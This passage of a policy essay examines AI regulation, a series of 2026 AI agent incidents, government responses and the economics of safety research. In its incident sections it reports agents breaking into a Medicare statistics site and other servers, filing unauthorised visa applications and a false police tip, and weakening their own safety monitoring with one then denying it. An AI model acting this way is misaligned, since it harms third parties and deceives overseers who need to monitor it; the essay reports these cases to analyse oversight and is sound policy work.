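In the worked example of a trial, the company releases the same system it tested. But frontier developers often have a newer model on sale before anyone has finished studying the last one. Estimates of the speed of progress also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two new models then substantially exceeded that trend as well,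 according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Laws take longer. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would apply only 18 months after it passed. In that time, task length would grow almost fivefold if it doubled every 8 months, and about fourteenfold if it doubled every 4.7 months. In June 2025, 18 months before UK AISI announced the Zero Energy result, the novices were just starting work in the biology laboratory. If Congress had passed a law that month based on what AI could and couldn't do, it would have taken effect at about the time AI models broke into UK AISI's best-defended network.

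That calculation leaves out the time it takes to write and pass a law. In November 2026, Australia announced new duties for frontier developers in response to an incident in June (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The government has set no date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

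Reassuring results about capability tend to expire sooner than alarming ones. If one model can take over a network, later models usually can too, so the finding remains true. If a model fails, the finding covers only that model, with the tools and computing that the testers gave it. Even for that model, a few failures prove little, because a model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts would still fail ten in a row about 6 percent of the time.

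This is a reason not to write a reassuring result into law, such as by exempting AI models from biological safety duties because of the 2025 trial. It is a weaker reason to write every alarming result into law, since the persuasion studies show how much a danger can shrink outside the laboratory. A law could instead require developers to repeat a regulator's chosen tests on each new model, so that the law wouldn't depend on any one result staying current.

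Some tests would be hard to repeat that often. The biology trial needed 153 people for 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody could do that for every new model. Running a model on Zero Energy costs a few hundred dollars, but the range took five months to build, and once every new model can solve it, regulators can no longer use it to tell which one is the most dangerous.

### Who paid, and who would have published

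British taxpayers paid for the cyber ranges, but UK AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and without its safeguards, which would have been very hard without OpenAI's cooperation. Companies do sometimes publish alarming results. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability at which it could attack many well-defended systems without human help. Customers also learn from such an announcement that the product is powerful, so it is weak evidence that a company would publish a merely embarrassing result.

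The biology trial had funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, and from two philanthropic organisations. An advisory board had to authorise publication, and two of its ten members represented funders. Requiring approval was reasonable because some findings about making viruses would be dangerous to publish. However, the result was fairly good news for AI companies, so its publication doesn't show whether the board would have approved a less favourable one. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which would have made the study harder to suppress.

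The study with the debaters has eight authors, five of whom work at UK AISI. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds a lot of work on AI risks, paid for the stealth experiment. That experiment made one of those risks look smaller, so it is harder to suspect that the funder got the answer it wanted.

Velez and colleagues didn't need any AI company's permission to run their experiment, because they put existing models on their own platform. A large AI company could have tested far more people, but only by secretly trying to change its own customers' political views, and it would probably not have wanted to publish the result. It could more safely use its own records to count how often users raise political topics at all. Velez and colleagues had to recruit and pay thousands of people to find that out for one policy.

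## What happened in 2026 when AI systems misbehaved

Tests miss some problems, and people who favour waiting expect companies and governments to fix those as they appear. Cochrane thinks this is how aviation became safe. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, caused enough trouble in 2026 to give some evidence about whether this approach works for AI. It requires someone to notice a problem, and then someone with the power to fix it to find out.

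### The Medicare breach

In the early morning of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister later gave to parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been instructed to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

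OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach. Its security team found it while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs, and had documented it by 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) says this review followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The company then took four more weeks to tell Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, so they found the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September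 that the public learned of the breach about fourteen weeks after it happened.

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords. But OpenAI knew about a flaw in a government server for four weeks while the server's owner did not, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

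A legal duty to report incidents would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to tell the victim within three days of discovering a breach, Australia would have known in mid-August, still eight weeks late. To shorten those eight weeks, the company would have had to watch its agents more closely while they ran. The Australian government caused the last few days of delay. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", so the agency handled it as a tip about faulty software, which staff normally check before alerting anyone senior. The more alarming news was that a foreign company's AI had already used the fault to break in.

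Services Australia could repair its own server but had no authority over OpenAI's agents. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Information Age expects the government to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Other agents

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one May incident, agents broke into a German website and used it as a message board for each other. Reuters, rather than OpenAI, made the incident public on 4 September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Reuters as reporting that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps".

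AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that an Anthropic test model submitted one visa application to the US State Department in May and 19 more in August. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the government. None of the applications reached the review stage, so the harm was again slight, but the first had been in the State Department's system for more than four months.

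The comparison with early aircraft fits these cases poorly, because bystanders notice a plane crash. The victims in these cases mostly depended on the AI company to tell them what had happened, and the company often didn't know.

Two later cases are more worrying for anyone who plans to react to problems as they appear. On 20 October OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" and result from agents being too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation. If agents can weaken the monitoring, OpenAI may take even longer to notice the next breach.

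### The PHP flaws

Reacting to a problem worked better in October, after security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. No AI system had misbehaved, and the researchers reported the flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) describes the fixes released on 21 October.

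News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that criminals would use AI to write attacks faster than website owners could install the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of large-scale attacks.

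This supports the view that society can adapt, since it didn't require a new law or an AI regulator. However, it relied on habits the security profession had spent decades developing. Before publishing a flaw, researchers usually report it privately and give the software's maintainers time to fix it. They also have good reason to report it, since finding a serious flaw builds their reputation. A company whose own agent has broken into someone's server has much less to gain from telling people.

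### Waymo and the California freeways

On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company says there were no collisions or injuries. A week later its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

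California could act quickly because driverless cars need permits there. A company first tests its cars with a human driver on board, then without one, and only then offers rides to the public. The state can restrict or suspend a permit at any stage. This resembles the two-stage rule that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, except that a company can still lose its permission after a successful trial. The permits haven't prevented experiments. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver in the cities where it operates.

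It helped that the police saw the cars misbehave. In October 2023 a driverless car from a competitor, Cruise, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later. Officials said the company had at first withheld video of the dragging. So even a regulator with strong powers can be slow when it needs evidence from the company.

Fast intervention can also do harm. In Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is also true on freeways, passengers who switch to human drivers are less safe while the ban lasts. Stopping a product is also easier than repairing it. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of the recalls had no fix yet.

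A permit for frontier AI could work similarly. For example, a regulator could bar a company's agents from the open internet but let them keep working inside closed test networks. The regulator would need a way to monitor the agents there, because it would have no equivalent of a highway patrol.

### How the US government reacted

In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) treats that order as part of a consistent effort to resist anything that might slow AI companies. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states that nonetheless have frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois. The laws deal with transparency,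 safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The usefulness of a reporting duty depends on what counts as an incident. California's law, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt, so the Medicare breach probably wouldn't have qualified. An agent that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

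By the spring of 2026, models such as Claude Mythos had made the White House worry about hacking. Trump planned to sign an order about this on 21 May but postponed it that day because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) says the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped them. An earlier draft would reportedly have asked developers to share their models up to 90 days before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June shortened this to 30 days.

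Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to cover, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. Participation is voluntary, and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for AI models. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not say what happens to a company that refuses, which leaves agencies room to create incentives.

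The Medicare breach happened about two weeks after Trump signed the order. Even if the order's reviews had been mandatory, they would probably not have prevented the breach, because they cover models that a developer is about to share with outsiders, and this agent was running inside OpenAI. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main US hacking law punishes intentional access, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the agent to enter an Australian server.

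In September six companies signed the voluntary accord, which at first had no dates for its commitments. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. In October the White House created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it.

On 9 October, according to AiSeek, the administration replaced voluntary reporting of safety incidents with a requirement that all AI companies report them to the government without delay, limit the damage and help the people affected. Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications prompted the change. AiSeek is a weak source for a claim about the law, and it also reports that the administration hasn't specified any penalties or enforcement process. A president generally can't fine a private company without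 a law from Congress that allows it. The requirement may therefore be closer to a strong request, although companies that want government contracts have good reason to comply.

In December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. Stan reports that by 31 December each company should have hired auditors, formed an internal team to monitor model safety, and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee review them.

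A year after trying to stop states from regulating AI, the administration had set up a review process, a task force and a schedule of commitments, which was fairly quick for a government. It did this without new legislation, as supporters of waiting would hope. But no outside auditor was required to have finished any work by early December, and the government still depended on the companies' cooperation for most of what it wanted to know.

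### FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR

Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the oldest, FRONTIER, on 23 July with four cosponsors, only seven weeks after publishing a much longer draft that contained it (*Congress moves at tech pace*). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the original version proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The sponsors of SAFE published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

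The bills differ most over who should test the models. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues for this in an endorsement of the original FRONTIER bill carried by Capitol Releases. He thinks AI moves too fast for anyone to write perfect rules and leave them unchanged. He would rather have verifiers compete, with the government holding them accountable for real-world outcomes.

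Private verifiers could also afford AI experts' salaries. But companies might choose whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products and could take their business elsewhere. Freedman's plan depends on whether the government can tell careful verifiers from lenient ones, which is hard when the disasters verifiers are supposed to prevent are rare.

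SAFE would avoid this by putting government evaluators inside the companies, but the government would have to find and pay those evaluators. After years of working at a company, they might also come to share its views. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long each can stay at one site partly for this reason.

All three bills would let the government block a dangerous model, but only MONITOR would require approval before release. SAFE would give the blocking power to the Commerce Secretary, who could also halt a model in an emergency almost as soon as the bill became law.

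If Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, the 18-month wait would delay most of its other measures until mid-2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, and they don't give starting dates for the other two bills. The sponsors are still collecting comments on the text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

Approval before release would not have covered the Medicare breach, since OpenAI wasn't releasing the agent. SAFE requires tests before a company uses a model internally, so government evaluators would at least have examined the model first. They might still have missed the problem, because an agent can behave well in thousands of tests and then do something new. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so nobody would have to prove that OpenAI meant to break in. But OpenAI would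 have owed little for a breach that did little damage, so it would have had only a small incentive to prevent the next one.

None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which reverses the aim of the December 2025 order. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants to let Utah and other states set their own safeguards. ARI and its allies had asked for the same thing in their September letter to the Senate.

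### What companies do without a law

Many people who oppose new laws expect companies to behave responsibly to protect their reputations. One way to test this is to check whether companies kept earlier promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping them. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights.

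The study measures disclosure, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unguarded. Some companies may have kept quiet about their defences to avoid helping thieves. But a promise that outsiders can't check is of little use to a government deciding whether it needs a law. OpenAI scored high, yet its agents still broke into other people's computers in 2026, and the score didn't guarantee that the company would tell the victims promptly.

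On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse get better.

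The training delay may have little effect. AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and could end the delay at any time, and its competitors haven't promised to wait. Still, the delay is hard to dismiss as publicity, because Anthropic is holding back its main product in a close race. Now that one company has shown that a delay is possible, a government would also find it easier to ask for longer ones.

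Companies sometimes invite outsiders to check their work as well, and these evaluators can correct a company without having any legal power over it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got access to Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably comes from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

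But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, and a government might well accept it, but legislators therefore have to take METR's word for the most important part of its finding. A watchdog could see such evidence without publishing it, and could demand it from companies that would never have invited METR in.

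Outside evaluation also depends on employees speaking frankly to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, and voluntary arrangements don't usually protect them.

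### What a list of incidents leaves out

OpenAI has the longest list of published incidents partly because it looked for them. It found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of runs, and a company that never did such a review could have worse agents but no published incidents. Dividing OpenAI's 19 cases by the number of runs would not show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many cases the review missed or the company chose not to publish.

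Near misses are even less likely to become public. Before it reached the Medicare site, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Australians know about that attempt only because the next one succeeded. If the Medicare site had also been secure, there might have been no email and no parliamentary documents, even though the agent would still have tried to break in.

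Aviation learned to collect this kind of information after a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia in December 1974 while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. In 1976 the government started a confidential system, run by NASA, for pilots and others to report such mistakes. The observatory that prof serious proposes would receive similar reports about AI, but an AI company may be more reluctant than a pilot to report a near miss, because the report can reveal how its newest model works.

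The list also leaves out prevented harms, as do the studies of earlier regulation. Nobody can know whether California prevented any crashes by taking Waymo's cars off the freeways. The same is true of voluntary precautions, such as Anthropic's decision to hold back its models.

We can also learn little about irreversible harm from the 2026 incidents. Services Australia could still repair its website three months after the breach. If the agent had instead copied a frontier model's weights to a server that OpenAI didn't control, criminals could have copied them any number of times in the eight weeks before the company noticed.

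## Why theory predicts too little safety research

An AI company needs good ways to monitor its agents to catch a breach in hours instead of weeks, and somebody has to pay for the research behind them. Around 1960, the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow set out a reason to expect private companies to do too little research of almost any kind.

Nelson's 1959 paper, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, is about research that seeks understanding more than a particular product. Such discoveries often turn out to be useful in many industries. The company that paid for the work usually operates in only a few of them, so it collects only part of the value. It will therefore turn down some projects that are worth far more to society than they cost.

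Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect too little research in general:

- Research is risky, and companies can't fully insure against its failure, because an insured company would have less reason to succeed.
- A company can't keep all the value of a discovery. Using it in a product reveals part of it, and employees who know about it move to competitors.
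- A discovery costs the same to make however many people use it. Once it exists, society gains most if everyone can use it free, but then nobody pays the discoverer.

Arrow expected the shortage to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly to other researchers. A patent or trade secret can help a company profit from a discovery, but only by keeping others from using it. That trade-off is especially bad in safety research, because a secret method of detecting deception in AI models protects only one company's customers. Selling the secret is also difficult because, as Arrow pointed out, buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

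Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't depend on profits, should finance research. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his earlier paper but no longer liked to treat public research merely as a response to market failure. If companies do a job badly, it doesn't follow that universities or governments do it well.

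Since research on capabilities has spillovers too, a special shortage of safety research would need further causes.

### Five companies

In a hypothetical example, five identical companies can all use the results of any safety research. If total spending on it is *X* million dollars, each company gains 100 ln *X* million dollars and the public gains 1,500 ln *X* million dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm. Returns diminish because each doubling of *X* adds the same benefit, about $69 million for each company and about $1,040 million for the public.

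When total spending is $*X* million, an extra $1 million of research brings each company $100/*X* million. A company acting alone will pay for more only while that return exceeds $1 million, so total spending stops at $100 million. If the five companies decided together, they would count their combined return of $500/*X* million and spend $500 million. The return including the public's gain is $2,000/*X* million, so the best amount for society is $2,000 million, 20 times what companies acting alone spend.

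A government could close the gap by paying 95 percent of the cost. Each company would then pay 5 cents of every dollar and would want more research until 100/*X* fell to 0.05, at *X* = 2,000.

A grant of 50 for the same research would not increase total spending. The companies wanted a total of 100, so they would cut their own spending to 50. This complete crowding out depends on the grant paying for work that companies would have done anyway, and finding out how often that happens requires data.

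Now suppose customers start paying extra for reliable models, so that each company gains 400 ln *X* instead of 100 ln *X*. Private spending rises to 400, but the research has also become more valuable, so the best amount rises to 3,500. The companies provide 11 percent of the best amount instead of 5 percent, yet the shortage has grown from 1,900 to 3,100. High spending by companies is therefore weak evidence that they spend enough.

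These figures are invented, so the sizes of the shortages are not estimates of real ones. The example helps separate the reasons a company might gain less than society does.

### Spillovers and upfront costs

The companies in the example ignore each other's gains, which is the spillover problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that it is probably severe in AI safety, because algorithms and ideas are easier to copy than factories. (Cristian Trout works for a company that insures AI, and one of his remedies is compulsory insurance, though his employer didn't fund the article.)

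He adds that companies have to pay for much of this research upfront, however many customers they later have. Competition can then make the research unprofitable even if nobody copies it. Suppose a safety method costs $50 million to develop and earns $1 per customer. A company with 100 million customers would develop it, but if five companies had 20 million customers each, none of them would.

Trout expects the shortage mostly in exploratory safety research, such as finding ways to build AI systems that can be mathematically proven safe. Several branches of safety research are only a few years old, so major discoveries may remain, but no company can be confident that it will be the one to profit. By contrast, companies have put a lot of work into reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer.

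One solution is for companies to pool the work. Trout expects that if the law made frontier developers buy catastrophe insurance from a single insurer they jointly owned, the insurer would fund safety research for all of them. In the five-company example, that would raise spending from 100 to 500. American car insurers already jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars. But Trout admits that an insurer wouldn't fund speculative new kinds of AI unrelated to the products it insures, so his remedy would do little for some of the research he considers most neglected.

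### Harm to outsiders

The largest number in the example is the public's gain of 1,500 ln *X*. Part of that gain is avoided harm to people who never dealt with the companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that companies have less reason to prevent harm when it is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. Someone who loses his savings to a scam may never learn that the scammer used AI, let alone which company made it.

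This is the market failure that Cochrane says nobody has named. It is also the best reason to think safety research is scarcer, relative to its value, than capabilities research. More capable models can do more damage to outsiders, while safety research usually reduces that damage.

### Racing

A company may neglect safety even when a disaster would hurt it as much as anyone. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

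Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case lowering safety only adds to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or safety stays at its maximum of 1 if that value is higher than 1.

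With *μ* = 1 and two teams that hate to lose (enmity *e* = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. With half as much enmity, the two teams would both choose complete safety. The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's skill, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. At *e* = 1, this knowledge raises the two teams' chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

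*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a longer race, in which two companies can respond to each other's speed. When they are level and only a little ahead of what society can safely handle, both can pause without a government making them. When they are further ahead of that limit, they race, presumably because the pause would have to last too long. If the risk of disaster is low, they may never pause at all. Secrecy does harm in this model. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make the slower pace harder to sustain, which makes sense because a company can't trust a pause it can't observe. In Armstrong's model, the teams have no agreement to check, so information only tells them how close their rivals are.

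In both models, companies choose their speed or their precautions, but not how much to spend on safety research. The models explain why a company might not use existing safety methods, and they apply to research only indirectly. A company too rushed to use a method has little reason to develop one, and it can assign the same engineers and computers to making its AI systems more capable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also mentions a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that is closer to this problem. In that model, when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed.

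### Buyers who can't judge safety

A customer can find out in a day whether a coding assistant writes working programs. It is much harder to find out whether it will delete the wrong files once in 50,000 tasks. If customers can't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, they won't pay the careful one more, so the careful developer can't recover what it spent on safety research. In most of the economic models that Trout reviews, products become less safe as their safety becomes harder for customers to observe.

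Companies have ways to deal with this problem, such as guarantees and outside testing. Some insurers now cover businesses against mistakes by AI systems, which gives the insurers a reason to check the systems first. Trout thinks this makes it harder to argue that there is a serious market failure, at least for small and medium-sized accidents.

Customers also judge an industry as a whole, so a careless company can benefit from its competitors' good reputation. American nuclear companies learned from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that one operator's mistake could ruin them all, and they set up an institute that inspects plants and does research. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but a federal regulator that could revoke licences backed it, and the companies created it only after the accident.

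### Where the public-good label fits

Researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several other institutions ask which parts of AI safety are really public goods in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025). The findings of safety research fit the label fairly well, since even those that companies try to protect tend to spread eventually. Computers and skilled researchers fit it badly, because those used on one project aren't available to another. Some tools are in between, since a company can share them without losing them but can also keep them secret.

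Blomquist and colleagues also warn that the label could do harm. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies that build frontier models may feel less pressure to provide it. And if people expect companies to give their results away, the companies may invest less.

Competitors can't free-ride on a company's own safeguards as they can on its research. A filter that stops one company's model from explaining how to make a weapon protects the public from that model, but a competitor's model still needs its own filter. So spillovers give a government a reason to fund research into better filters, but not to pay for each company's filter. If a company doesn't install one, the problem is harm to outsiders, and the usual remedies are rules or liability.

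The five-company example assumes that only total spending matters. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some public goods depend on the best effort and others on the weakest link. Developing a reliable test for deception would be a best-effort problem, because five projects costing 20 each might all fail where one costing 100 would succeed. Misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a criminal can try a fifth model after four refuse. Then more research by the most careful company helps only if the least careful one adopts the results.

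### Jones's estimate of what society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person.

Jones then assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, that the danger comes once, in ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of the risk. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and he gives no weight to future generations in this calculation. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

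Since nobody knows the right figures, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The risk of extinction, for example, ranged from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent.

The best amount to spend can be zero because it depends heavily on how well the spending works. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in his main case brings about $3 of benefit. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the first dollar would bring 60 cents of benefit, and society should spend nothing. The best amount would also be zero if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Jones has no data on how much a dollar reduces the risk, so his simulations use a range of guesses.

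Research would be only part of Jones's total, which covers anything that reduces the risk. One percent of American GDP is more than $300 billion a year, and the model doesn't account for whether there are enough capable people to spend that much well. It also has a single decision-maker spending on everyone's behalf, so it doesn't predict what companies would do on their own. But Jones thinks that AI companies' actions have "clearly huge externalities", and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

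Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the race model, reaches a similar conclusion with Thornley about catastrophes in general, including nuclear wars and pandemics. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on prevention, so governments don't need to accept any controversial view about the distant future to spend more.

### Safe products sell

Customers may reward companies for making AI controllable, as Bryan and Teodoridis suggested. Trout gives the example of hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as fact. This makes banks and other cautious customers hesitate to use AI, so a company that solved it would gain a large advantage. Where failures are frequent and harm the customers themselves, Trout expects competition to produce plenty of research. Companies may even do too much research if they spend mainly to take customers from one another.

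*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing companies, which build products on it. The companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, but the developer may invest too little because it doesn't collect the full benefit of its work. Frontier companies are in the developer's position when other businesses build on their models.

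The objection is weakest for rare disasters, because a customer who has never seen one has little reason to pay extra to avoid it. Trout mentions a survey in which about 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted more priority for safety research. When the question included everyday problems such as biased decisions as examples, about as many wanted more, but fewer wanted "much more". He infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. The survey supports this only mildly, because it recorded opinions, and some of the researchers would benefit from the funding.

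### Large companies capture more of the benefit

The fewer companies there are, the less each loses to spillovers. If two companies shared the industry's gain in the example equally, they would spend 250 instead of 100, and a single company would spend 500. Free-riding is also harder than in the example, because a company often needs its own researchers to understand and apply what its competitors discover. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so spillovers between them may be a fairly small problem.

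But even a single company would ignore the public's gain, so it would provide only a quarter of the best amount. Arrow argued that a monopoly also gains less from an invention than a competitive company does, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopoly was already making. Its only advantage as an inventor is that it may keep more of the invention's value.

### Liability can supply the motive

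If courts made companies pay for all the harm their models did, companies would have a reason to fund research that prevents it. Suppose the public's entire gain in the example is avoided harm, and each company is liable for a fifth of it. Each company's stake rises from 100 ln *X* to 400 ln *X*, and spending rises from 100 to 400. The best amount is still 2,000, since liability only changes who bears the harm.

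So even perfect liability leaves four-fifths of the research undone, because each company still ignores what its research would save the other four. If the companies also shared the cost of research, they would spend 2,000, which neither liability nor cost sharing would achieve alone.

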